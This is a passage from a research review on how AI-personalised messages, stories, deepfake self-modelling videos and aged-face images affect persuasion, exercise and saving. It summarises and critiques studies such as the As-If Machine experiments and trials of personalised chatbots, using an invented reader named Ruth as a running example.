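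Posts fitted to the wrong person drew smaller donations in the first experiment. In the second, they raised 11.0% of the bonus, almost the same as generic posts. In both experiments, though, people rated AI-written posts less persuasive when they were aimed at somebody else. On a scale from 1 to 7, the generic AI posts in the second experiment scored 4.94, the correctly tailored ones 4.93 and the wrongly tailored ones 4.55. Human-written posts showed no reliable difference. Perhaps GPT-4.5 followed the profile more conspicuously than human writers did, so mismatches were easier to see.

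A correct profile did not improve those ratings, and a wrong one lowered them by 0.39 points. Even where tailoring helps, errors can cancel the benefit. If a correct profile adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 2, a system has to be right more than two-thirds of the time for tailoring to beat sending everyone a generic message. Real mistakes would usually be milder than those in these experiments, where the profile was wrong about everything. Ruth supplied her own facts, so her chatbot should make few errors at first, but it could easily keep writing about a mortgage she has since paid off.

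### Five days with a chatbot that knows the user

Most of these experiments lasted minutes, but Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with no personal information, one that remembered the previous days' conversations, or one that had a profile from the long questionnaire. Participants rated both personalised chatbots as knowing them much better than the one with no personal information.

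The personal information made no detectable difference on most outcomes. People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed, and found it more competent and useful, at about the same rate whether or not it had information about them. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these changes to repeated exposure. That probably explains much of the increase, but every participant talked to a chatbot every day, so there was no comparison group to show whether some of it was due to the changing daily topics or to people getting used to the questions.

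Personalisation also didn't change people's self-efficacy, which is their belief in their own ability to handle what they face. This is discouraging for anyone hoping that a chatbot's knowledge of Ruth would give her the confidence to open a workshop, although five days is a short time and the conversations weren't meant to build confidence.

After the first day, people with personalised chatbots reported being less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people with the ordinary one, by 0.35 SD in the memory group and 0.41 SD in the questionnaire group. As the researchers acknowledge, the memory chatbot had a different set of instructions, which told it how to personalise. Such instructions may have made the advice less appealing in both groups. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may dislike a system that seems to know them before they have got to know it, but this can't explain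 the memory group's result, because that chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. People in every group became more willing to take advice over the five days, and the questionnaire group largely caught up with the group using the ordinary chatbot.

People may also have told the memory chatbot more about themselves. The number of pieces of personal information in users' messages rose in all groups but fastest in the memory group. That group averaged 3.34, against 3.04 for the ordinary chatbot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People in the memory group did not report more open or intimate conversations than the other groups did. If the difference is real, they were disclosing more without noticing it and giving the system more material for the next day's profile.

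By the end, the questionnaire group was more comfortable than the ordinary group with asking a human expert for advice, by 0.29 SD, while the memory group was not. So the method of personalisation can matter even when the average effect of personalisation is close to zero.

### Why the results conflict

Averaging the published studies doesn't yet show how much personalisation adds to persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants to compare messages by language models with messages by humans. It found a difference of 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. Only one of the seven studies, the GPT-4 debates, involved any personalisation, so the average provides almost no evidence about its effect.

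Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers changed when they tailored a message. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence, and found that tailoring had changed the wording to suit the reader but left the arguments largely the same. This made for a clean experiment, but it means the null result applies to presenting the same case differently. A system that found a different reason for each person might do better.

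Tailoring can also damage the message. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, asked GPT-4 to advertise a smartwatch to people who were either "down-to-earth and traditional" or open to new experiences and artistic. The ad for traditional people described health monitoring and payments, while the ad for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and hardly mentioned what it did. Among 189 participants in China, matching the message to personality had an effect for only one of four combinations of topic and trait. The researchers then told GPT-4 to cover the same main features in every version and change only the style. Among 219 new participants, matching had an effect in nearly all the comparisons, mostly between 0.32 and 0.45 SD.

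Like Matz and colleagues, they compared messages for opposite personalities and had no generic version, but they did report which version people preferred overall. Some versions were better for nearly everyone. For flu vaccination, the whole sample preferred the down-to-earth message by about 0.4 SD. Given the size of the matching effect, even the more open and artistic half probably preferred it on average, just less strongly. If so, a system that sent those people the "matching" message would have given them the less effective one on average, even with accurate profiles.

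The quality of the generic message also matters, because a good one leaves less room for improvement. The donation experiments, in which participants could react to posts with like, neutral or dislike, provide some evidence of this. Among human-written posts, tailored ones received better reactions than generic ones in both experiments. Among AI-written posts, which people liked more to begin with, tailored and generic versions did about equally well. This may be partly a ceiling effect, since participants could do no more than like a post. But it suggests that tailoring will matter less as generic AI writing improves, unless tailoring improves just as fast.

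Researchers also disagree because they measure different things. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people in the UK spend a few minutes discussing topics such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with GPT-5. They prompted the assistant to be extraverted or introverted, and to argue for or against the topic. People rated the assistant as more persuasive, competent and trustworthy when it shared their opinion, but their opinions moved more when it disagreed with them. Matching the assistant's personality to the user's made no difference to how persuasive people rated it or how much their opinions moved, and introverts trusted the introverted assistant less than extraverts did.

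As in the Utah Valley deepfake study, no group simply answered the questions twice, so some of the change may be strong first answers becoming milder when people were asked again. Still, the result is a reason not to substitute ratings for measured change. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in experiments on conversations about charitable giving, where an AI's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on donations.

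### Whether findings about arguments apply to stories

Most of this evidence concerns arguments and appeals, but there are good reasons to expect something similar from stories. Readers of "Murder at the Mall" didn't need to resemble Katie to be horrified by her death. Much of a story's hold on readers comes from curiosity, suspense and good prose, and giving the heroine Ruth's home town won't make a dull plot interesting. If a well-written story already has most of its possible effect, personal details would add only a little, as they did in the political conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues included storytelling among the eight strategies they gave their chatbots. The instruction to provide information worked best, and none of the others improved on the basic instruction by more than 1.37 points. However, this was storytelling inside a political discussion, which is very different from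 a nightly serial.

Political arguments may be an unusually poor test of how much tailoring adds. Immigration has the same effects on wages whoever reads about them, so a reader's profile can change the emphasis of an argument but not its evidence. Whether Ruth should leave her job, however, depends on facts about her, so those facts can be part of the case for leaving. If she reads an ordinary novel about a woman who opens a workshop, she can tell herself that the heroine had no mortgage. An episode in which the heroine has exactly Ruth's mortgage, and pays it, removes that objection.

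The profiles also differ. Argyle and colleagues used a limited set of demographic and political characteristics, and they allow that information that is harder to obtain might have more effect. Ruth has told her chatbot what her husband thinks of her plan, and a campaign's voter file would not include this.

The Google DeepMind trial is some evidence against this expectation. It dealt with people's own relationships and drew on long questionnaires, yet personalisation changed little. But participants could tell even the ordinary chatbot about their relationships during each conversation, so the trial compared having more personal information with having less. Readers can't add personal information to a generic story in this way, so the difference between a tailored and a generic story could be greater than the difference between the two chatbots.

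A mistake may also weaken a story more than a donation appeal, which is over in a few lines. If a dead parent answers the telephone in one of Ruth's episodes, she may start looking for other errors. Tailoring could therefore have larger positive and negative effects in stories than in arguments, and these would partly cancel out in an average.

The political results are thus a good reason not to assume that personalising stories makes them much more persuasive, but a poor estimate of how much it adds. A little evidence favours personalised stories. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites a study in which readers rated personalised "mirror" stories by GPT-4 as more engaging than generic stories by an AI or a human. If more engaging stories are also more absorbing, they should persuade more. But Eder's participants rated the assistants that changed their opinions least as the most persuasive, so readers'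 preference for personalised stories doesn't show that the stories changed their beliefs.

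## Stories written about the reader's own life

Two large experiments in 2026 measured whether writing a story about one's own life changes opinions on public policy. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a web application in which people write stories imagining how a policy failure would affect them personally. They co-write these stories with an AI system that suggests continuations.

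The researchers wanted to increase psychological closeness, meaning how concrete and personally relevant an event or risk feels. A flood forecast for one's own street next week feels closer than a flood on another continent in 2080. Very few people have lived through a failure of the satellite network, and learning from one would come too late to prevent it. A story might teach them some of what they would have learned from the experience. Ashkinaze and colleagues measured closeness separately from opinions because earlier attempts to make risks feel closer had inconsistent effects on attitudes and behaviour. According to the University of Michigan's project page, *The As-If Machine*, the project also aims to make other people's experiences feel less distant, but both experiments had participants write about themselves.

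### From a form to a story

Marcus, an invented participant in the satellite experiment, writes on the intake form that he lives in an Ohio suburb. He says he relies most on paying by card and keeps almost no cash. In an emergency, he says, he would want to reach an older relative to check that she has her medication.

The software turns these answers into a short profile, which it passes to four agents. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions:

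1. The Initializer writes an opening scene of at least 100 words. Marcus might be at a supermarket till when the machine rejects his card.
2. The Predictor works out what the attack would do to someone in his position.
3. The Storyteller joins the opening and the consequences into a plot of about 100 words, which Marcus never sees.
4. The Autocompleter helps him continue from the opening scene. When he pauses in mid-sentence for three-tenths of a second, it offers a short continuation that fits his profile, the plot and what he has written so far. He presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing to ignore it.

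The researchers had fixed much of the plot before Marcus filled in the form. Their instructions required attackers to break into a satellite ground station, the participant's cash to become a problem, and calls to the chosen person to fail. The disruption had to last for days and still be going on at the end, with no rescue or hopeful turn. The researchers also told the agents not to make any arguments about policy, so that participants would have less to argue against.

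In early tests, people objected when they typed "I was" and the Autocompleter supplied an emotion they didn't feel. The researchers therefore instructed it to leave thoughts and feelings to the writer. Across both experiments, participants accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions (about one in six). The accepted text tended to add places and objects, while participants' own words were more often about what they felt, feared or wondered.

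### Closeness and opinions in the two experiments

The first experiment, on science funding, involved 1,007 US adults in April 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 333 of them to spend about six minutes writing about a medical appointment. In the opening scene, the participant learns that the earliest appointment with a specialist is 14 months away because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has cut a grant for training specialists. Each person had answered questions on the form about their greatest health concern, finances, ways of unwinding and usual Friday afternoon.

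There were two control groups. One read an expert-written story about a girl cured of cancer with a new immunotherapy. Earlier researchers had used this story to encourage support for science. The other group used the same writing system for an unrelated story about either meeting a celebrity or sounds turning into colours.

The second experiment, in August, had 894 participants and the same three groups. Its topic was a cyberattack on satellites, and the expert-written story came from a NATO workshop on how such an attack would affect everyday life. Ashkinaze and colleagues registered their hypotheses and main analyses for both experiments in advance. The table gives the average advantage of people who wrote about themselves and the topic, in standard deviations (SD), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

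| Topic and outcome | Against the expert-written story | Against unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, closeness | 0.36 (0.22 to 0.49) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.94) |
| Science funding, policy attitudes | 0.16 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.10 (−0.05 to 0.24) |
| Satellite security, closeness | 0.38 (0.24 to 0.51) | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.05) |
| Satellite security, policy attitudes | 0.54 (0.39 to 0.69) | 0.67 (0.52 to 0.82) |

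The closeness results are nearly identical on two very different subjects, which makes a fluke unlikely. The effect also held among people with unfavourable views of AI. But one of the two closeness statements in the first experiment was "I can clearly imagine how cuts to scientific funding could affect me, personally". Participants had just spent six minutes imagining that, so they were very likely to agree more than people who had read about somebody else's child.

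Opinions on science funding changed very little. The 0.16 advantage over the expert's story was barely statistically significant, and the advantage over unrelated writing, about celebrities and colours, was not significant. The 0.16 also slightly overstates the effect, because readers of the expert's story ended up a little less supportive than people who did the unrelated writing. Participants who wrote about a delayed appointment wanted the NIH to receive 19.4% of federal spending, compared with 16.8% among those who wrote about something unrelated. The two groups gave almost the same rating for how much American science had benefited them over the past decade, 3.84 and 3.83 out of 5.

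People who wrote about themselves rated satellite security as substantially more important to them, averaging 83.1 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 71.9 for readers of the expert's NATO scenario and 68.6 for the unrelated-writing group. This item alone would be weak evidence, because a question about personal importance is very similar to one about closeness. But their support for spending was also 0.51 SD higher than that of the scenario's readers, and their stated willingness to oppose politicians or ballot measures that would cut funding was 0.41 SD higher.

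The expert's NATO scenario was not very persuasive, however. Its readers scored only about 0.12 SD higher on policy attitudes than people who had written about something unrelated, while the meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard suggests that an average story shifts beliefs by about 0.35 SD. If the expert's story had been that effective, the advantage of writing about oneself would have fallen from 0.54 to roughly 0.3 SD. That would still be large compared with the fraction of a point that personal data added to the effect of political chatbots, though the two figures measure different things.

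### Why opinions moved more on satellites than on science

Familiarity with a topic explains some of the differences in how much participants' views changed. Before the science experiment, 488 people rated their familiarity with science funding at 1 or 2 out of 7. In this group, writing about a delayed appointment raised support by 0.32 standard deviations (SD) relative to the expert's story and by 0.21 SD relative to unrelated writing. Among participants who knew the topic better, both differences were practically zero. On satellites, the effect relative to the expert's story was also larger among less familiar participants, at 0.68 SD compared with 0.47 SD for the others.

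This pattern is plausible but not firmly established for opinions. When the researchers analysed familiarity as a continuous scale, only its link with closeness remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Familiarity also can't explain the gap between the two topics. Participants reported almost the same average familiarity with each, about 2.8 out of 7 for science funding and 2.9 for satellite security. Even the people who knew more about satellites changed their opinions more than the people who knew least about science funding.

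Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that opinions on science funding were more settled to begin with than opinions on satellite security. Someone may know little about how the NIH spends its money and still have a firm view on whether the government should spend more on science. Many people have never needed a view on satellite security, so making that issue feel personal may change their opinions more easily.

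The evidence is indirect. Over two years, a large archive of US news contained 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. In the control groups, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in opinions on science funding and 0.7% on satellites. In written comments after the task, 13.7% of participants in the science experiment mentioned a view or knowledge they already had, compared with 6.5% in the satellite experiment. Participants who felt one standard deviation closer to the satellite issue were 0.62 standard deviations more supportive, compared with 0.41 for science funding.

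All of this fits the explanation, but the experiments didn't test it. A test would need to vary how settled people's opinions were, for instance by comparing topics that differed in little else. Ideology also explained little of the variation in responses, only 4% even on science funding.

The difference between the two experiments' results may also come from the questions. Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced the first experiment's two attitude questions with seven for the second, after answers to the original two changed so little. One of the original questions asked how much science had benefited the participant in the past decade. Even a moving story about a future shortage of specialists gives readers little reason to change their answer to that. The researchers found that a better interface, a different mix of participants and scores already near the top of the scale did not explain the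 gap, but these checks don't show what would have happened if they had asked comparable questions about both topics.

The satellite stories may also have taught people more that was new to them. Many participants hadn't realised that card payments and banking depend on timing signals from satellites, and about a third of the comments on what had worked were about this kind of everyday dependence. Some people noticed for the first time that they never carried cash. Practical information like this could change an opinion even without a personal story. The NATO scenario also described everyday consequences and had little effect, but people may learn more from following a failure through their own evening than from reading about it.

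If the settled-opinion account is right, Ruth's nightly episodes might do little to change her view of payroll work, which she has had twenty years to form. They could influence her more on a question she has never considered, such as whether to share a workshop with a stranger.

### Implausible and false details

The instructions asked for specific details, which helped some participants and put others off. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme in comments about what had worked and also in comments about what had not. Every story used the same wait, whatever the participant's health concern, and some participants found it absurd for the symptoms described. Others believed the wait but not that a lost training grant had caused it. In the satellite experiment, 29 of 78 substantive complaints were about implausibility. One participant called the story "a bit too doomsday to be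 believable".

Unlike readers of a finished story, participants who co-write one can take the plot somewhere the researchers didn't foresee, so a detail that was reasonable in the opening may make no sense three paragraphs later. Even so, complaints about plausibility were more common in the experiment where opinions moved more, so they didn't prevent an effect on average.

Two participants in the satellite experiment reported that the system suggested untrue details about their own lives, including a call to an aunt who had died. The form had no question about which relatives were alive, and the instructions called for concrete detail, so the model had to guess. Nobody checked the stories against participants' lives, so smaller errors could have gone unrecorded. A co-writer can refuse a suggestion, but Ruth receives finished episodes and would have read about the call before she could object.

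Complaints about unsuitable suggestions were much more common, making up about a third of the substantive complaints in each experiment. These suggestions often interrupted the writer or took the story in an unwanted direction. In the science experiment, many also repeated the premise, so the researchers rewrote the instructions to discourage this before the second experiment.

The stories could also be too personal for their purpose. In the science experiment, about 13% of complaints came from people who had focused on their own medical trouble and lost sight of science funding as a public question. In the satellite experiment, 17% of complaints were that the story described personal disruption without explaining how the attack caused it or what policy could have prevented it. A reader who spends seven minutes trying to reach his mother in such a story may finish with strong feelings about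 her without forming a new opinion about satellite security.

Ashkinaze and colleagues connect this with older research on news, which found that reports about a single case may not change views about the system behind it. They suggest tying the private story to the policy through a believable chain of causes. The scheduler's explanation of the lost grant was meant to do this, but some participants didn't believe that part.

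### Which part of the machine had the effect

The As-If Machine combines a personal opening, suggested continuations and the participant's own writing, and the experiments tested these together. Its advantage over the expert's story therefore does not measure the effect of personalisation alone, because the two groups also differed in whether they read or wrote and in what the story contained. In the science experiment, one group had a story of loss and the other had one of success.

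Comparing with the unrelated-writing group controls for the act of writing with the system. But that group had not thought about satellites, so the 0.67 SD difference includes any effect that thinking about satellites for seven minutes would have had, with or without the system.

A further experiment could separate the effect of tailoring a story from the effect of co-writing it, using four groups and the same satellite attack in every story. Two groups would read a finished story, one about a stranger and the other about themselves. The other two would co-write a story from an opening about either a stranger or themselves. The difference between the reading groups would measure how much tailoring adds to a story's effect, and comparing it with the difference between the writing groups would show whether tailoring adds more when people co-write.

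Participants who accepted more of the AI's text felt no closer to the issue than those who accepted less, and their opinions were no different. Participants' sense of control over the story was also unrelated to their opinions. This suggests that the AI's continuations may have done little beyond keeping people writing, and that the opening scene and participants' own imagination mattered most. However, participants chose how many suggestions to accept, so the comparison isn't randomised.

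Absorption in the story seems to have mattered less than closeness to the issue. Readers found the story of the girl with cancer more emotionally affecting than co-writers found their own stories (4.57 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale), but the co-writers felt closer to the issue. A statistical model of both experiments attributed 59% of the effect on opinions to paths through closeness or absorption, and most of that to closeness alone. But participants reported closeness, absorption and opinions in the same sitting, so the opinions could have produced the closeness. Someone who had just decided that satellite security was important might then have said it felt relevant to her life.

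Participants answered all these questions immediately after the task, so the experiments can't show whether their opinions had reverted a week later. The experiments also measured only stated intentions, such as an intention to vote against a candidate, and not actual behaviour.

### Liking a story and being changed by it

*Perfectly to a Tee* (Bhattacharjee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested personalisation while keeping more of the story the same. The 346 participants, aged 18 to 25, were 174 paid online workers and 172 students on a computer science course. Each chose a common negative thought from a list of six, such as worrying about the future or achieving less than other people. They rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed it and how strong the associated emotion was, and then described their circumstances.

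The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to read a human-written story about a young adult who had made some progress with the same kind of thought. The other half read a version that GPT-4 had rewritten to fit the circumstances they had just described. GPT-4 was told not to add new advice. Both versions ended with a question for the reader to answer in writing.

Afterwards, participants rated their belief and emotion again. Among the online workers, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.64 points after a personalised story and 0.26 after the original, a statistically significant difference. Among the students, it fell by 0.65 and 0.49 points, which was not a significant difference. The gap between the two groups' results is small enough to be due to chance, so they don't really conflict. Judging from the published standard errors, the personalised story's advantage was about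 0.35 standard deviations of the change scores for the workers and 0.14 for the students. Emotions weakened slightly more after personalised stories in both groups, but neither difference was significant, even though the researchers used one-tailed tests.

Participants' opinions of the stories favoured personalisation more consistently. Both groups found the personalised version easier to relate to, by nearly 0.6 points out of 7. They also agreed more that it had helped them think of ways to manage negative thoughts, by 0.72 points among the workers and 0.62 among the students. Yet the students' belief in the negative thought fell by only 0.16 points more with the personalised version. The helpfulness ratings alone would have suggested a clear benefit for both groups.

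Participants also wrote longer answers after personalised stories, averaging 44 words against 31 among the workers and 34 against 25 among the students. This suggests that they were more engaged, but not that they felt better.

The comparison still can't separate the effect of personalisation from that of rewriting, because GPT-4 did both. *MirrorStories* (2024) used a design that can, in which each of 26 students read a human-written story, a generic AI-written one and an AI-written one that reflected their own identity. But the experiment measured only ratings of satisfaction, quality, engagement and how personal the story felt.

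*When a Story Feels Like Mine* (Quan, Olalere and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised health stories on 31 people aged 61 to 82. Participants described a health habit they wanted to change, what got in the way and why the change mattered to them. A language model decided what kind of support each person needed, selected a practical strategy, usually from a library of 36, and wrote a first-person story in which an older adult uses the strategy and makes some progress. Each participant read two of these stories and two fixed ones. One story of each kind was humorous, but humour had no significant effect on any rating.

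Participants rated the personalised stories 0.58 points higher on relevance and 0.40 points higher on how easily they could relate to them, on seven-point scales. Ratings of empathy and authenticity did not differ reliably. More than half of all ratings were the maximum of 7, which left little room for higher scores. When participants had to choose one of the four stories, 26 of the 31 picked a personalised one as the most relevant, and 22 picked a personalised one when asked which narrator they empathised with most.

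The gain in relevance comes partly from the choice of comparison, since both fixed stories were about eating habits. Someone who wanted to start walking again would find a story about walking more relevant, even if it had been written for someone else with the same goal. Comparing against a fixed story about each common habit would have been a fairer test.

Quan and colleagues based their system on the theory that seeing similar people succeed strengthens self-efficacy, but they didn't measure self-efficacy. Participants' comments suggest that both the situation in a story and the strategy it describes have to suit the reader. One participant thought that checking the pressure in her bicycle tyres was "too small of a step for me" and preferred a story in which the narrator pumped them up.

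Both studies presented the stories as other people's experiences. The personalised stories for young adults began by introducing "someone's experience that might resonate with you", and those for older adults appeared as posts from members of online communities. One young adult found it reassuring to know that other people struggled in the same way. Other people did have broadly similar struggles, because the original stories came from real young adults, but GPT-4 had created the close match to the reader's own circumstances. Other readers were suspicious because they thought it improbable that a stranger had been through exactly what they had just typed into a form, so the story had less effect on them.

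If the resemblance reassures people, some of the benefit may depend on a false belief that the person in the story exists. A researcher could test this by telling half the readers how the story was made. Ruth already knows how her episodes are made, so they can't comfort her in this way, though they may still give her ideas.

Neither study followed people after the session. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not track whether participants acted on the stories, and Quan and colleagues did not measure health behaviour. One older adult said that a "two-day rule" in her story might help her return to exercise, but nobody checked whether she did.

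## Pictures, voices and videos of the user as they might become

The personalised health stories for older adults let readers follow the progress of someone rather like themselves. Self-modelling instead shows people images, video or audio of themselves succeeding at something they cannot yet do. For example, if Ruth has never used a lathe and is nervous of it, a self-modelling video would show her turning a table leg well.

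Before generative AI, someone would have had to film many of Ruth's clumsy attempts and splice the good moments together. *FakeForward* (Clarke, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes that method as very labour-intensive and replaces it with a deepfake, made by filming someone who already has the skill and putting the learner's face on that person's body.

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, built a version for home exercise. They filmed three women and three men, each with a different body type, doing the exercises well. Each user photographed their own face and chose the body they would most like to have. Software swapped the user's face onto that body, kept the facial expressions in time with the movements, and produced a 30- to 40-second clip.

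In their audio version, the user first read a few cheerful and a few sad sentences aloud, and a commercial service used the recording to clone her voice. Each day she typed in a goal and five words describing her ideal self. GPT-4o turned these into a short first-person pep talk, built around the phrase "I am a ... person", and the cloned voice spoke it.

### Believing one can, and seeing oneself as someone who does

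He and colleagues describe two ways such a clip could lead to action. The first is through capability, as watching herself use the lathe might raise Ruth's self-efficacy, so that she tries it and keeps going after the first ruined leg. The second is through identity, since people put more effort into things that fit who they think they are or are becoming. The clip might lead Ruth to see herself as a furniture restorer who happens to work in payroll.

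A training video could work by both routes, but a photograph of Ruth edited to look thirty years older doesn't teach her how to save for a pension. If she saves more after seeing it, that is probably because the old woman in the picture feels like her.

Virtual reality can combine the two. *Looking Back From the Future* tested an exercise in which people acted as their successful future selves and looked back on how they had got there. According to the summary in *Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024), the virtual version made people feel more similar to their future selves, picture them more vividly and like them more. The same exercise without a headset improved only vividness and liking.

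### Aged faces and retirement savings

*Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), by Hal Hershfield and colleagues, popularised the technique of showing people aged pictures of themselves. Its premise was that people save too little because they don't identify with their future selves. In one experiment, people who saw such a picture rated their future self 1.1 points more similar to them, on a seven-point scale, than a control group did. They also put more of their salary into a hypothetical retirement fund.

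The UK's Money and Pensions Service points out in *Increasing saving with future self computer aged photos* that the samples were very small and that the researchers called the evidence preliminary. The aged pictures may have worked partly because they were more fun than the usual pension advice.

Hershfield and Daniel Goldstein, another of the original researchers, later helped to test the idea on real savings in *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane and colleagues, 2023). The study randomly divided 48,853 customers of a Mexican pension fund into two groups. During August 2018, half received eight messages inviting them to meet their future self. Those who followed the link could take a selfie, see it aged by about 20 years, and read a question asking how much they wanted to save so that the person in the picture would live well. The other half received ordinary reminders to save,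 with a link straight to the savings page.

The aged faces had no significant effect on either of the main outcomes registered before the trial, which were signing up for regular deposits and making any voluntary contribution. The researchers then analysed one-time contributions separately, which they had not planned to do. In the aged-face group, 412 people (1.7%) made one, compared with 355 (1.5%) in the control group, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

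Only 28% of the first group took a selfie, so the effect on people who saw their aged face could be larger than the group average. But even if all 57 extra contributors were among the 6,843 people who took selfies, they would make up less than 1% of those people.

The aged-face group also deposited 54% more money in total. Robalino and colleagues advise caution because so few people contributed that a handful of large deposits could account for much of the gap. Their estimate that a wider roll-out would bring in 470 pesos of savings for every peso spent is based on the 54% figure, so it deserves the same caution.

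Aged photographs can also backfire. Yeung and Chung (2025), in *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, randomly assigned 203 Hong Kong workers to see either an aged or a current photograph of themselves. Those who saw the aged version felt more negative about their future selves and, as a result, less close to them, whereas the theory requires them to feel closer. The participants were 41 on average, and people of that age may react worse to seeing themselves aged than 20-year-olds do.

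### The user's own face in a training video

Clarke and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests of whether the face matters. Participants tried an exercise after watching a model demonstrate it, and again after watching a video with their own face on a model's body. According to the University of Bath's *Deepfake shows its positive face*, the researchers chose models who looked like the participant and were better at the exercise, but not impossibly so. In all six exercises, which included planks, squats and press-ups, participants did more repetitions or held the position for longer after seeing themselves, regardless of the order of the videos.

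This comes close to measuring how much tailoring adds, because both videos demonstrated the exercise and the main difference was whose face appeared. Participants could tell which video showed them, and may have tried harder out of surprise or amusement. They still did more press-ups, but any effect of surprise should fade as users get used to the clip.

In a second experiment, people who saw their own face on a skilled public speaker felt more confident and competent. These are the participants' opinions of themselves, and an audience might not have noticed any improvement.

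### Four weeks of exercise with an idealised self

He and colleagues tested whether the effect fades. Their first trial lasted a week and had 28 participants, with nine in the video group, ten in the audio group and nine in a control group that received only spoken instructions. The researchers assigned people according to their physical condition, to keep the groups similar. Once a day, everyone held a wall-sit (sitting against a wall with no chair) for as long as they could, then did crunches until they had to stop.

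The second trial dropped the audio group and ran for four weeks, with 16 people in the video group and 15 controls. Eighteen of these 31 people came from the first trial and continued for three more weeks. Participants exercised at home, filmed themselves as proof and received $20 for each full week.

The researchers scored each day's performance as a percentage change from that person's first day. The table gives each group's lead over the control group in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. For someone who did 40 crunches on the first day, a 28-point lead is about 11 crunches.

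| Group and time | Wall-sit | Crunches |
|---|---|---|
| Video, end of the one-week trial | 31 (−52 to 115) | 62 (17 to 108) |
| Audio, end of the one-week trial | −47 (−129 to 34) | 24 (−20 to 68) |
| Video, last week of the four-week trial | 31 (6 to 56) | 28 (12 to 44) |

After one week, the video group was reliably ahead on crunches but not on wall-sits. By the fourth week it was ahead on both. The controls also improved from practice alone, by roughly 13 points a day on the wall-sit in the first trial.

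The audio result is inconclusive because its intervals include both a large benefit and a large harm, so "no significant effect" doesn't mean a cloned voice is useless. The interviews suggest why the voice might have had little effect. Some participants thought it sounded funny or didn't resemble theirs, and one said that you stop thinking about it once you start exercising. People also hear their own voice partly through their skull, so even an accurate copy can sound wrong to its owner. A wall-sit also depends on posture, which a pep talk can't show the way a video can.

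### What such small groups can show

With nine people in each group, a simple comparison of averages has a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least about 1.4 SD. That is four times the average effect of a story on beliefs in Braddock and Dillard's meta-analysis. Measuring people every day helps, but there are still slight signs of the exaggeration common in small studies. In the one-week trial, the video group was ahead by an estimated 40 points on wall-sits and 31 on crunches midway through the first week. After the 13 newcomers joined, the estimates for the same week fell to about 18 and 15, although fitting a curve to four weeks of data may also have changed them.

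The intervals in the last row of the table are probably too narrow. Only 15 people were still active at the end of the second trial, so the intervals shrank mostly because it had more days of data. (The paper's appendix counts 17 who completed the trial, and its totals add up to 32 participants instead of 31.) The statistical model also allows each person a different average level but assumes everyone in a group improves along the same curve. This assumption conflicts with the interviews, in which some people described trying to beat their score every day and others described aiming for the same number each time.

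Dropouts could also have biased the comparison. In the control group, the people who stayed had enjoyed the exercises more at the start than those who left, while the video group showed no such difference. He and colleagues argue that this makes their result conservative, since the video group still did better than the keenest controls. Their argument is reasonable, but only about eight of those controls remained.

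It is also unclear what produced the video group's lead. The control group had no daily video, so the lead combines the effects of watching a good demonstration and looking at an enviable body with whatever the user's own face added. A fairer control group would have watched the same clips with the models' original faces. The first-day scores are also a problem, because the researchers recorded them after the video group had watched its clips. An immediate boost like the one in FakeForward would have raised the group's starting score, so the results would not show it.

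### Why the improvement slowed

Habituation is a weakening response to something encountered repeatedly. In the four-week trial, the video group quickly pulled ahead of the control group, but by about two weeks its rate of improvement had begun to fall towards the control group's. In the last week the two groups improved at about the same rate, and although the video group was still ahead, there was no reliable sign that its lead was growing.

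Participants' interest and perceived competence followed a similar course, rising sharply in the video group, peaking between the fifth and seventh days, and then dropping towards the control group's level. Confidence about exercising held up better. He and colleagues conclude that the clips acted as a catalyst at first and then lost their novelty, but that by then participants had adopted the idealised self as their own standard.

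The lead may last simply because someone who trains harder in the first week is stronger in the fourth, even if she now ignores the clip. The slowdown could be physical too, because the people who have improved most have the least room left to improve. To find out whether the later viewings matter, a researcher could stop showing the clips to half of the video group after two weeks. If their lead lasted as long as the other half's, the later viewings had added nothing.

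People may have got used to these particular clips. Each person in the second trial had only four, two for each exercise. One participant blamed the repetition for his loss of interest and suggested small weekly changes. Another had roughly doubled their crunches but still found the standard in the video out of reach. An AI system could make a new clip every week that shows the user performing just above their current level, but this trial did not test that.

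### Talking to oneself at sixty

Pataranutaporn and colleagues built a system that lets users talk with their aged face. Users aged 18 to 30 described their lives so far, including high and low points, and the work, money and family they hoped to have at 60. Software gave their portrait wrinkles and white hair. GPT-3.5 expanded their answers into a backstory and chatted with them as their older self, using phrases such as "when I was your age". Someone who hoped to teach biology might hear from a retired teacher who remembered helping a struggling student pass.

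The character's instructions describe the user as "a successful" member of whatever profession they had named. A 60-year-old Ruth would therefore remember a thriving workshop, regardless of its real chances of success. The opening messages do mention that the future might turn out differently.

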